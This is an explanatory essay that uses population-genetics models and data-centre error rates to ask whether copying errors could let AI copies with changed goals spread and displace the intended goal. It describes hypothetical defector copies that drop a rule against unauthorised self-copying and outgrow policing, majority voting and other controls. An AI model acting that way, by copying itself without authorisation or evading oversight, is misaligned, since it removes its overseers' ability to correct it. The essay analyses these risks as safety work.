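# Could Defecting Goals Take Over a Population of AI Copies? What Mutation, Selection and Drift Models Say

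## What would it take for goals to evolve in a population of AI copies?

Population genetics uses mathematics to describe how inherited variants become more or less common over time. Biologists developed it to study genes, but its equations apply to anything that multiplies, varies and passes on its differences, and computer programs can do all three. Since at least the early 2000s, writers on nanotechnology and AI have used these ideas to ask whether self-copying machines would evolve away from what their makers intended. Operators can run many copies of an AI system at once, and those copies can make more copies as long as there is hardware to run them. A copying error might change one copy's goal. If that copy's successors inherit the change and multiply faster than the rest, the new goal could eventually displace the original without anyone intending it.

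Suppose that a trillion copies of one AI system are running with the same goal, and that new copies replace them in each copying generation, which lasts about a day. Each new copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a defector, which means that a copying error changes its goal, the new goal makes it act against the one its builders meant the population to keep, and its successors inherit the change. These three figures are the running example from here on, and they are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured the error rate, and a trillion copies is far beyond the scale of current projects. OpenAI's attack on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 used roughly 10,000 agents at once, according to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026).

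### Conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in these rates. He meant the conditions to apply at every level of biological organisation. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls them perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's idea.

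A miscopied AI supplies the variation. Whether it leaves more or fewer successors than its neighbours depends on what the changed goal makes it do and on who decides which copies to make. Inheritance is the condition that engineers can most easily control. If the operators start every new copy from one stored master file, an error in a running copy disappears with that copy. If each copy makes the next one from its own current state, or if the error is in the master file, the successors inherit it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) drew a design rule from similar criteria: machines that produce strictly the same design generation after generation can multiply without evolving.

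Four processes then determine what happens to a variant. Mutation creates it. The mutation rate, u, is the chance, each time a copy is made, that it becomes a defector through an uncorrected, inherited change. In the running example, u is 10⁻⁹ and the number of copies, N, is 10¹². Selection is the effect of unequal copying, and the selection coefficient, s, is the defectors' net growth advantage per generation. If s = 0.01, defectors leave 101 successors for every 100 left by the same number of loyal copies. This advantage is net of policing, in which other copies, or the system that runs them, find and remove defectors, so good policing makes s negative.

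Drift is change caused by chance alone. For example, a power cut may stop the only machine that holds a defector before it has left any successors, no matter how large its advantage would have been. Fixation is the end point, when every copy descends from one variant and carries its change.

### Price's equation

The American scientist George Price found a compact way to write down how much selection is going on. In its simplest form his equation is

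Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is any numerical trait, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative copying success, w, is the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the average number. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

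The derivation takes a few lines, and Gardner (2020) sets it out in full in *Price's equation made clear*. Each individual counts in the next generation in proportion to w, so the new average of the trait z is the average of the product wz. Since w averages to one by definition, the old average of z equals the average of w times the average of z. Subtracting this from the new average gives the covariance of w and z.

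For a population with two types, let z be 1 for a defector and 0 for a loyal copy, so the average of z is the defectors' share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies are defectors, and each loyal copy leaves one successor while each defector leaves 1.1 on average. The next generation has 900 loyal copies and 110 defectors, so the average number of successors is 1,010/1,000, or 1.01. For a defector, w is therefore 1.1/1.01, or about 1.089. The average of wz is 0.1 × 1.089 = 0.1089, and subtracting the old average of z, 0.1, leaves a covariance of 0.0089. This matches a direct count, in which the defectors' share rises from 10 percent to 110/1,010, or 10.89 percent.

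If p is the defectors' share, the general result for two types is

Δp = s · p(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait, and the rest is the slope that relates copying success to it. Selection needs both. With the same 10 percent advantage, a lone defector among a trillion copies has an expected gain of a tenth of a copy in its first generation. Once defectors are half the population, the same advantage adds about 24 billion of them in a single day. Lo and Zhao prove a related result for populations with fixed inherited behaviours: adaptation by natural selection can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type starts out rare enough. (Agents that learn or redesign themselves escape this limit.)

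The simple equation assumes that successors resemble their predecessors perfectly. Price's full version accounts for mutation by adding a second term, the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by the parent's success. On the first day of the running example there are no defectors, so the trait does not vary and the covariance is zero. The second term equals u. At a rate of one in a billion, a trillion copies would produce 1,000 new defectors a day, so the miscopied AI in the opening scene would be one of about 1,000. If defectors had a 1 percent advantage, new errors would add more of them each day than selection did until their number passed 100,000, which would take about ten weeks.

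None of this predicts whether defectors have an advantage. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by the definitions of its terms, and that forecasting requires a model of the mechanism. We would still need to find the values of s and u.

### How much selection?

The technologist Perry Metzger thought the outcome hardly depended on such details. He wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, challenged this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) by asking how much selection pressure there would be.

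He first considers corporations, which compete, fail and occasionally spin off new firms. But a new firm resembles its parent only loosely, and selection can accumulate for only about as many generations as the resemblance lasts, which for companies is a handful. DNA copying introduces about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage therefore has time to spread, which he calculates takes 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. Complex adaptations come from many repetitions of this process.

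Self-copying nanodevices are a harder case for him because they could copy themselves with digital fidelity, but he gives three reasons to expect almost no evolution.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting the replication instructions so that flipping any one bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. A miscopied device would then fail outright, when it might otherwise have worked slightly differently. A reader asked in the comments why a simple checksum would not be enough. Another replied that a mutant might still work if the error damaged the check, but not if it damaged the decryption routine, because the device could no longer read its instructions.

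Encryption does not catch every inherited fault. A bent robot arm might build more bent arms even though the blueprint is intact. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, but he expects them to have very little effect on copying. In his example, a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a mutant every 999.99999 seconds. Even if the fault correlated perfectly with faster copying, the covariance would be tiny because copying success hardly varies.

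His last reason is that there would be few generations. The devices would soon run out of matter, and there would then be resources for new ones only if a substantial fraction of the existing ones kept dying.

For evolution to produce complex adaptations, on his account, all of the following have to hold:

1. there are entities that replicate;
2. their characteristics vary substantially;
3. their reproduction varies substantially;
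4. characteristics and reproduction stay correlated;
5. offspring inherit characteristics with high fidelity over many generations;
6. newly created individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population;
7. all of this continues through many iterations.

The running example assumes the first condition and the last three. Copies replicate, digital copying preserves a change almost perfectly once it has slipped through, and the whole population turns over every day for as long as anyone keeps it going. These assumptions make a large difference to the argument from tiny advantages. The lucky nanodevice has an s of about 10⁻⁸. In a population of a trillion that copies itself daily, a lineage growing steadily at that rate would go from one copy to half the total in about 7.6 million years, which is short compared with the trillion years that some people want an institution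 to last. (Most such lineages would die out by chance while still small, since a new variant's odds of spreading are only about twice its advantage.) So a shortage of generations would not stop goals from evolving among AI copies, and protection depends mainly on conditions two to four not being met.

### One lost stop rule

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that the seven conditions may be necessary for evolving complex structures, but pointed out that evolution can have important results without producing new ones. His example is a population of nanobots carelessly designed to keep replicating until a separate circuit shuts replication off. A mutation in one nanobot's code leaves its offspring without a working circuit. Its descendants then multiply exponentially, so a single step of selection is enough to cause a disaster.

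This seems right, and it overcomes two of Yudkowsky's three obstacles. The mutant keeps copying after the others have stopped, which gives it an enormous advantage and makes copying success vary a great deal. It also needs few generations. Encryption remains an obstacle, because if every flipped bit ruins the entire instruction set, no mutation can remove the stop rule and leave the rest working, though Bostrom himself describes his nanobots as unwisely built.

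It is less clear whether an AI system could be brittle in that way. Freitas and Merkle quote earlier remarks by Yudkowsky that evolved organisms tolerate small random changes because evolution built them out of such changes, while deliberate designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily. Neural networks are arguably closer to organisms here, since training also builds them through many small adjustments. Encrypting the stored file would still protect it against errors in storage and copying, but only until the system decrypts the file to run it.

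Bostrom's reply changes what we need to calculate. A new ability that takes many steps evolves by cumulative selection, in which each change has to arise and become common before the next can build on it. Losing a rule takes only one event, and there are usually many more ways to break a part than to build one, so we need to calculate the fate of one rare variant. That depends on how often the variant arises (N times u per generation), whether it escapes chance loss in its first few generations, and whether it grows after that. For AI copies, this later growth also depends on how the loyal majority responds, a factor absent from Bostrom's nanobot case. A copy that has lost its rule against making unauthorised copies could have a large advantage on an idle network but a strongly negative s on one where other copies check for this.

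Biologists have recently taken up the dispute for present-day AI. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in April 2026 on what they call evolvable AI. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution and would then be particularly hard to control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he thinks they overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer with the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They and Boudry disagree mainly about how soon AI systems will meet the conditions for evolution. A population built to last raises the opposite problem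 of how to keep at least one of those conditions unmet for a very long time.

### The claim that goals could last a trillion years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known case that AI could preserve a set of values over very long periods. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions out of AI systems that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone would want such an institution, and the strongest version of their argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power.

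They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a subjective probability of at least 20 percent fairly robust. They are confident that digital error correction can preserve information, but less sure that AI systems would keep their goals while learning new things. They concede that they have no argument that rules out every source of change.

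One proposed remedy is to have many AI systems judge a question independently and take the majority view. This protects against scattered random changes, but it would fail if the changed systems had multiplied until they were the majority. Whether they could do so is a question for population genetics, and the lock-in claim depends on the answer.

In the running example, a trillion years at one generation a day is about 3.65 × 10¹⁴ generations. With 1,000 new defectors in each, about 3.65 × 10¹⁷ defectors would arise. To expect fewer than one over the whole period, the builders would have to cut u from 10⁻⁹ to below about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. By Forethought's reasoning, that is not absurd, because a linear increase in redundant hardware cuts the error rate exponentially, provided that errors occur independently. If the builders cannot get u that low, some defectors will appear, and stability will depend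 on what happens to them.

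## What is the chance that one defector's descendants take over?

Most lines of defectors die out by chance while they are still small, even when the changed goal gives them an advantage. To calculate the chance that a line takes over, we need a rule for which copies leave successors, and population geneticists mostly use one of two rules.

### Two models of copying

The Wright–Fisher model, which goes back to Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, replaces the whole population at once. Applied to AI copies, it runs like this:

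1. There are N copies, some of them defectors.
2. Each of the N places in the next generation draws a parent at random from the current copies. The draw favours each defector over each loyal copy by a factor of 1 + s.
3. The new copy inherits its parent's goal.
4. The old generation disappears and the draw begins again.

Suppose a single defector's change is neutral, meaning that it does not affect how often its carrier is copied or removed. Each of the N places in the next generation goes to a descendant of some other copy with probability 1 − 1/N. The defector therefore leaves no descendants with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 37 percent for any large N, whether a thousand or a trillion. According to the textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), even an enormous 10 percent advantage lowers this only to 33 percent.

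Chance has a proportionally smaller effect on common variants than on rare ones. If a share p of N copies are defectors, the change in that share over one generation of random draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. When half of a trillion copies are defectors, chance typically changes their number by about 500,000 a day, or one millionth of them.

Patrick Moran's 1958 model replaces copies one at a time. *Moran Process* describes each step as two random picks. The first chooses an individual to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the second chooses which individual the new copy replaces, with equal odds for everyone. This resembles a data centre that restarts copies separately, while Wright–Fisher resembles a fleet that restarts all at once every night. A copy lasts N steps on average, so N steps make one generation. LibreTexts' *Random Genetic Drift* equates a Wright–Fisher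 generation with N/2 Moran steps, so a Moran population drifts twice as fast per generation. Apart from that, the two models agree when N is large.

Moran's version has a short exact solution. The number of defectors rises by one when a defector replaces a loyal copy and falls by one in the opposite case. The rise is always 1 + s times as likely as the fall, however many defectors there are. This is a gambler's game with a slightly unfair coin, and with r = 1 + s, a gambler who starts with one chip wins all N with probability

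(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

For a small advantage and a large population, that is about s.

### Haldane's 2s

In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane found that a new variant with a small advantage survives with probability 2s. The argument rests on an insight of Fisher's, which *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains: while carriers of a variant are rare, we can follow them in isolation from the rest of the population. Let π be the chance that a defector's line never dies out. The defector leaves a random number of successors, with a mean of 1 + s, and its line dies out only if every successor's line does. Under Wright–Fisher draws this gives

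1 − π = exp(−(1 + s)π)

When s and π are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)π + π²/2. Cancelling terms leaves π = 2s.

A defector with a 1 percent advantage therefore has about a 2 percent chance. The approximation is less accurate for large advantages. For a 10 percent advantage, it gives 20 percent, while the equation gives 17.6 percent. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations of one variant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results were close to 2s for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones.

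Moran's model gives s and Haldane's argument gives 2s because they assume different amounts of variation in how many successors each individual leaves. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove for a wide class of copying rules that the chance is 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in that number. The variance is 1 under Wright–Fisher, which gives 2s, and 2 over a lifetime in Moran's model, which gives s. More unequal copying lowers the odds for a defector with an advantage because its line is more likely to die out early by chance.

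### Kimura's formula and its three regimes

Haldane's argument assumes an infinite population, in which the line of a neutral or disadvantaged defector always dies out. In a finite population, such a line can take over by luck, because it only has to reach N copies. Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) gives one formula that covers all these cases.

Let π(p) be the chance of takeover when defectors make up a share p. Today's chance has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible chances. In one generation selection changes p by about sp(1 − p), and drift adds a variance of p(1 − p)/Ne. Here Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one; for now, take it to equal N. If the change per generation is small, these two effects must balance:

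s · p(1 − p) · π′(p) + ½ · [p(1 − p)/Ne] · π″(p) = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving π″ = −2Ne·s·π′. The chance is 0 when there are no defectors and 1 when there is nothing else, so the solution is

π(p) = (1 − exp(−2Ne·s·p)) / (1 − exp(−2Ne·s))

One new defector starts at p = 1/N, which gives

π = (1 − exp(−2s·Ne/N)) / (1 − exp(−2Ne·s))

Textbooks usually give the formula for diploid organisms such as humans, which carry two copies of each gene. N individuals hold 2N gene copies, so a new variant starts at a share of 1/(2N), and both exponents in π(p) have a 4 in place of the 2. After substituting each version's starting share, the two formulas differ only in the denominator, where the diploid version has exp(−4Ne·s) instead of exp(−2Ne·s). Each AI copy here has one parent and carries one version of the goal, so the one-parent form applies. Kimura noted that the derivation also holds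 for asexual organisms.

What the formula gives depends on the product of Ne and s:

- If Ne·s is well above 1, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the chance is about 2s·Ne/N. This is Haldane's 2s when Ne = N.
- If Ne·s is close to zero, both exponentials are nearly linear, s cancels, and the chance is 1/N. Every copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.
- If Ne·s is well below −1, the chance is about 2|s|·(Ne/N)·exp(−2Ne·|s|), which falls exponentially as either the population or the disadvantage grows.

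With N = Ne = 10¹², as in the running example, the results are:

| Selection coefficient s | Chance that one defector's line takes over |
|---|---|
| +10⁻² | 2 in 100 |
| +10⁻⁶ | 2 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in a trillion |
| −10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| −10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| −10⁻⁶ | 10^−868,595 |

A disadvantage of one in a trillion has little effect, leaving the chance within a factor of about three of the neutral value. A disadvantage of one in a million makes takeover by a single line practically impossible. Even among the 3.65 × 10¹⁷ defectors expected over a trillion years, the average number whose lines take over would be about 10^−868,577.

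This is why the sign of s matters more than any other quantity in a large population. Reversing the sign of s without changing its size changes the chance of takeover by a factor of exp(2Ne·|s|), which is e to the power of two million when s is one in a million. Cutting the mutation rate tenfold only cuts the number of takeovers tenfold. An engineer would therefore prevent more takeovers by turning a tiny advantage for defectors into a tiny disadvantage than by making copying a thousand times more accurate.

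However, the formula follows only one defector's descendants and leaves out the new defectors that errors keep adding, so a population can still contain defectors when s is negative.

### How often takeovers start, and how long they take

To get the rate of takeovers, multiply the number of new defectors per generation, N·u, by the chance that each one succeeds. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, trace this simple step to 1969, although the formulas for the chance itself date from the 1920s and 1930s. If defectors have an advantage and Ne = N, the rate is

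N·u × 2s = 2Nus

In the running example, a line that will succeed starts about every 500 days (0.002 per day) if the advantage is one in a million. If the advantage is 1 percent, 20 such lines start every day.

For neutral changes, the rate is N·u × 1/N = u, which doesn't depend on population size. A larger population produces more neutral variants, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. *Probabilities of fixation* gives a more intuitive reason. Any copy's ancestry, traced back far enough, joins the single line from which the whole population descends. That line passes through one copy per generation, so it picks up neutral changes at the rate u. If u is one in a billion per day, that is about one change every 2.7 million years. The result matters most for any part of a goal that nothing checks.

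A line with an advantage s needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to take over a population of N copies. Growing from one copy to half the population takes about half that time, and replacing the rest takes as long again, because the last loyal copies dwindle as slowly as the first defectors multiplied. For a trillion copies and a 1 percent advantage, the total is about 5,500 generations, or 15 years at one generation a day. For an advantage of one in a million, the formula gives about 150,000 years, but this is nearly double the actual time, because a line that survives has usually had a lucky start.

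A neutral takeover lasts about 2N generations. Any two copies have the same parent with probability 1/N, so their ancestral lines take N generations on average to meet. The lines of all the copies take about twice as long to meet in one ancestor, and half of that time is the wait for the last two to join. For the running example, 2N generations is two trillion days, or 5.5 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. *Length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation* gives a standard deviation for the takeover time that, converted to one-parent copying, is about 2.9 billion years.

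These rates and times describe takeovers that happen one after another, which would not be the case in the running example. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a later chapter of the same textbook, estimates that advantageous variants take over one at a time only if fewer than about 0.01 of them arise per generation. In the example, 1,000 arise per generation. At an advantage of one in a million, tens of thousands of other successful lines would start before the first had taken over, and no single defector would become the ancestor of the whole population.

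In biology this crowding slows adaptation, because beneficial mutations compete with each other. Among AI copies it would speed up the loss of the original goal, because every defector line displaces loyal copies, whichever line wins. If we add the daily supply of new defectors to the growth from selection, defectors reach half the population after about 19,000 years at an advantage of one in a million, and after about four and a half years at 1 percent. So for a large population with frequent errors, Kimura's formula is best used to test whether defectors can spread at all, and the time to fixation of one line is best treated as an upper limit on how long the original goal would last.

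### When a trillion copies behave like a thousand

So far we have assumed that Ne equals N, but in nature Ne is almost always much smaller. *The Population-Genetic Environment* puts the average bacterial species at around 10²¹ individuals, yet no species appears to have an Ne above about 10⁹.

One cause is bottlenecks. When population size varies, Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes over time, which depends mostly on the smallest sizes. Suppose a failure once a year wipes out all but 1,000 random copies, and the operators rebuild the full trillion from them by the next day. The ordinary average stays close to a trillion, but Ne is about 365,000.

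Another cause, very important in bacteria, is that selection acts on whole genomes. A cell with many slightly harmful mutations is likely to have no descendants in the long run, so the future population comes from a small minority of cells. Price and Arkin (2015), in *Weakly Deleterious Mutations and Low Rates of Recombination*, predict that a well-mixed bacterial population of a trillion, the same size as in the running example, has an Ne below 10 million. They conclude that selection is a significant force only when s is above roughly 10⁻⁷. This mechanism would probably be weaker among AI copies, because it needs a large stock of small inherited differences, and accurate digital copying would keep that stock low.

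Unequal copying seems more relevant. Operators are unlikely to let every running copy produce one successor. Suppose instead that each day they pick 1,000 copies at random and make the next trillion from those. The variance in successors is then about a billion, and Ne is about 1,000. This has several effects:

- Small advantages stop helping defectors. At s = +10⁻⁶ the takeover rate drops from one in 500 days to the neutral rate of one in 2.7 million years.
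- Small disadvantages stop holding them back, and for s = −10⁻⁶ the rate rises from practically zero to the same neutral value.
- Neutral takeovers finish in about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, where they would otherwise need billions of years.
- Large effects still count. A 10 percent disadvantage makes Ne·s equal to −100, and a takeover remains out of the question.

If the 1,000 sources were permanent master files, only errors in those files would be inherited, though each error would reach a billion copies within a day. The operators would also have only 1,000 files to inspect. Copying from a few sources therefore looks sensible if the checks on those sources are strong, but risky if safety depends on defectors being very slightly less likely to be copied.

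In intermediate cases, the protection is very sensitive to Ne. Suppose N is still a trillion, the error rate one in a billion and s −10⁻⁶. If Ne is 10 million, the chance of a takeover at some point in a trillion years is about 1.5 percent. If Ne is one million, a takeover starts roughly every nine million years.

### Constant size and constant advantage

Kimura's formula assumes that the number of copies stays fixed. In a growing population the average copy leaves more than one successor, so more new lines survive their first few generations, and in a shrinking population fewer do. If operators rolled out an AI system quickly, it would therefore be more exposed to early defectors than the formula implies. The models here also assume a single well-mixed population, so they would not describe copies scattered among distant stars.

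The assumption that s stays constant is harder to defend. Kimura considered the case where s varies at random from one generation to the next. If the average advantage is small compared with the variance, even a common variant with an advantage may fail to take over. In his example the average is a tenth of the variance, which fits an advantage that averages 0.1 percent but typically varies by 10 percentage points either way. Starting from 1 percent of a very large population, such a variant takes over only about 3 percent of the time, while one with a constant advantage would almost certainly take over.

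By the same calculation, a variant with an average *disadvantage* of 0.1 percent and the same swings, also starting from 1 percent, has about a 0.3 percent chance of taking over, however large the population is. If s were constant, its chance would be as negligible as those at the bottom of the table. Numbers like 10^−868,595 therefore apply only if the disadvantage is constant. The disadvantage may vary for AI copies, because s depends heavily on policing, and one software update could weaken the policing of a trillion copies on the same day.

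## How often do computers pass on an unnoticed error?

The running example assumes that one copying in a billion produces a defector. To compare this with real machines, we can split the mutation rate into four factors:

u = (chance of a hardware error) × (chance that no check catches it) × (chance that successors inherit it) × (chance that it makes them defectors)

Operators of large data centres have measured how often hardware errors occur and how many go unnoticed. Whether new copies of an AI inherit an error depends mostly on how the operators make them. The chance that an inherited error produces a defector depends on how neural networks respond to damage.

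### Where hardware errors come from

A cosmic-ray neutron, or a particle from slightly radioactive packaging, can flip a stored bit without lasting damage to the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. Memory can also fail permanently, and the error then returns whenever a program uses the bad cell. A processor core may have a defect that makes it miscalculate, often only for certain instructions, inputs or temperatures. An error of any kind that changes data or a result without being detected is called silent data corruption.

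Faulty hardware can give wrong results without crashing the program, contrary to what software engineers used to assume. In 2021, Google engineers described "mercurial cores", which passed every manufacturing test but sometimes gave wrong results, and which had corrupted encryption keys and database indexes (tianpan.co, *When the Hardware Lies*, 2026). Other companies have also found faulty chips in their fleets, and Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* gives Alibaba's figure as 361 defective parts per million. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors, and links the difference to the density of newer chips.

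These figures are shares of devices, and we need a rate over time. The most detailed one comes from Google, where Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found between 318 and 1,857 silently corrupting chips per million on 11 computing platforms. They estimate the overall share at about 1,000 per million and treat the platform figures as lower bounds, because their tests do not find every bad chip. When they tested defective processors, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. They also added checks to thousands of real training jobs, where defective AI accelerators had a median of 916,000, or one every 45 days. (Medians may understate the total, which depends heavily on the worst chips.)

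*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest data on AI training, which come from the Chinese company ByteDance. The researchers monitored training jobs for 35 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. They found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three caused a visible failure.

An older comparison comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta attributed roughly 1.4 percent of hardware failures to silent corruption on GPUs, which would be about six of the 419 interruptions.

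| Fleet | Events counted | Rate per chip per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google accelerators (Mitra and colleagues) | Wrong outputs, with one chip in 1,000 defective | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ByteDance training (Lei and colleagues) | 18 confirmed incidents | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 3 training | About six interruptions | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The agreement is partly luck, because one incident can include many wrong outputs and most silent errors don't interrupt anything. Still, one error per 100,000 chip-days seems a reasonable working figure. That rate is tiny per operation. If a GPU performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, ByteDance had one incident per 7 × 10²³ operations.

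A few faulty devices cause most of the unnoticed errors. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent faults. The number fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs by replaying the jobs that had exposed them. Some gave a wrong result in every replay, and others in about one in 100 million. Hardware mutations in a population of AI copies would therefore tend to come in bursts from the same machines.

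It is less clear whether the faults are there from the start. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, because 40 percent of the faults appeared around a year after deployment. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that only show up after months of use. An institution that kept replacing its chips for a trillion years would face both problems, and new designs can bring new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the failure modes that Meta had to resolve when it added AMD's GPUs to its fleet.

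### Codes, checksums and hashes

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data. Each extra bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each single-bit error makes a different combination of these checks fail, and the combination identifies the bit to flip back. The usual version corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two, but it can miss errors of three or more bits.

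This works well for memory. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 GPUs for 855 days and found that GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than other GPU hardware. (They did not count single-bit errors, which the code corrects automatically.)

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file or message. The receiver recalculates it and requests a new copy if the two values differ. The links between NVIDIA's GPUs do this with every packet of data.

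Long-term storage needs such checks too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* summarises a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which researchers wrote roughly 97 petabytes of data and found 500 errors, or one per 190 terabytes. At that rate, about one in 200 copies of a one-terabyte model file would be damaged. If a trillion copies were made each day without checks, about five billion would be damaged. A randomly damaged file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum, so even with that check, about one damaged file a day would get through.

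A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum, built so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. With 256 bits, a randomly damaged file has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, of matching the original's hash. Suppose a population makes 10²⁰ copies a day, 100 million times as many as in the running example, and continues for 10¹² years. That is about 3.65 × 10³⁴ copyings. Even if every one of those copies were corrupt, the expected number that the hash would miss is

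3.65 × 10³⁴ × 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³

For random damage to stored files, then, detection is practically a solved problem.

### Repeating a computation and voting

A hash can protect a file because someone already has the right version, but a computation produces something new, so engineers repeat it on different machines and compare the results. If three machines each err independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3p² − 2p³. When p is one in a million, this bound is 3 × 10⁻¹². It falls to 10⁻¹⁷ with five machines, 3.5 × 10⁻²³ with seven and 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ with nine, so each extra pair reduces it by a factor of about 300,000.

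Even if unprotected copying produced a defector one time in a million, nine machines would bring u below about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, the trillion-year limit in the running example.

The same reasoning shows how much hardware a long computation needs. With k-fold repetition, the chance that a step fails is roughly e^(−ck), where c depends on how reliable the parts are. The chance that any of w steps fails is then at most about w·e^(−ck). To keep this below a target δ, k must be about ln(w/δ)/c. Hardware per step therefore grows only as log w, and total work as w log w. Forethought relies on this result to argue that computation can stay accurate over very long periods.

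John von Neumann proposed the result in the 1950s for a harder case, in which the parts that count the votes are also unreliable. His argument for the logarithmic cost was heuristic, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it, according to Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*. Pippenger's own version alternates computing steps with correcting steps. Suppose that three versions of a bit are each right with probability ξ and that the voting gate works with probability ρ. The vote is then right with probability of at least

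ρ(3ξ² − 2ξ³)

If ρ is below 8/9, this is always less than ξ, so voting makes things worse. Pippenger's scheme works when ρ is above about 0.904. At 0.984, which is still far less reliable than real chips, it takes roughly twice as many steps as an error-free computation.

Repeated voting does not reduce the error in a single bit to zero. When ρ is close to 1, the error settles at about 1 − ρ, the error rate of the last voting gate. To get below that rate, a system has to keep its answer spread over many wires or machines so that it never depends on one final gate.

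Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis prove in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that the logarithmic increase in parts is unavoidable for computing parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones). For almost all functions, though, Pippenger (1985) showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* that a constant-factor increase is enough. In both cases, the number of extra parts matters less than the main assumption, which is that parts fail independently.

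### What the hash calculation leaves out

The hash calculation covers only damage to a file that already has a trusted hash. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how an error can also arise during computation, when a particle hits the circuits that multiply and add numbers in an NVIDIA H100 GPU and flips a bit in the sum. The codes that protect memory do not cover those circuits, so the GPU writes the wrong sum to memory as valid data, and the codes then preserve the error.

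A hash has the same limitation if a running copy saves its own state and calculates the hash afterwards. Hashing more often helps, but it is slow. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, hashing the output of every small GPU program added 684 percent to the running time. Hashing only where machines exchange data added 4.3 percent but could not show which calculation had gone wrong. A faster approach is to repeat a sample of the work. Lei and colleagues built a system that does this and also compares calculations that training already performs twice. It adds less than 1 percent to the running time.

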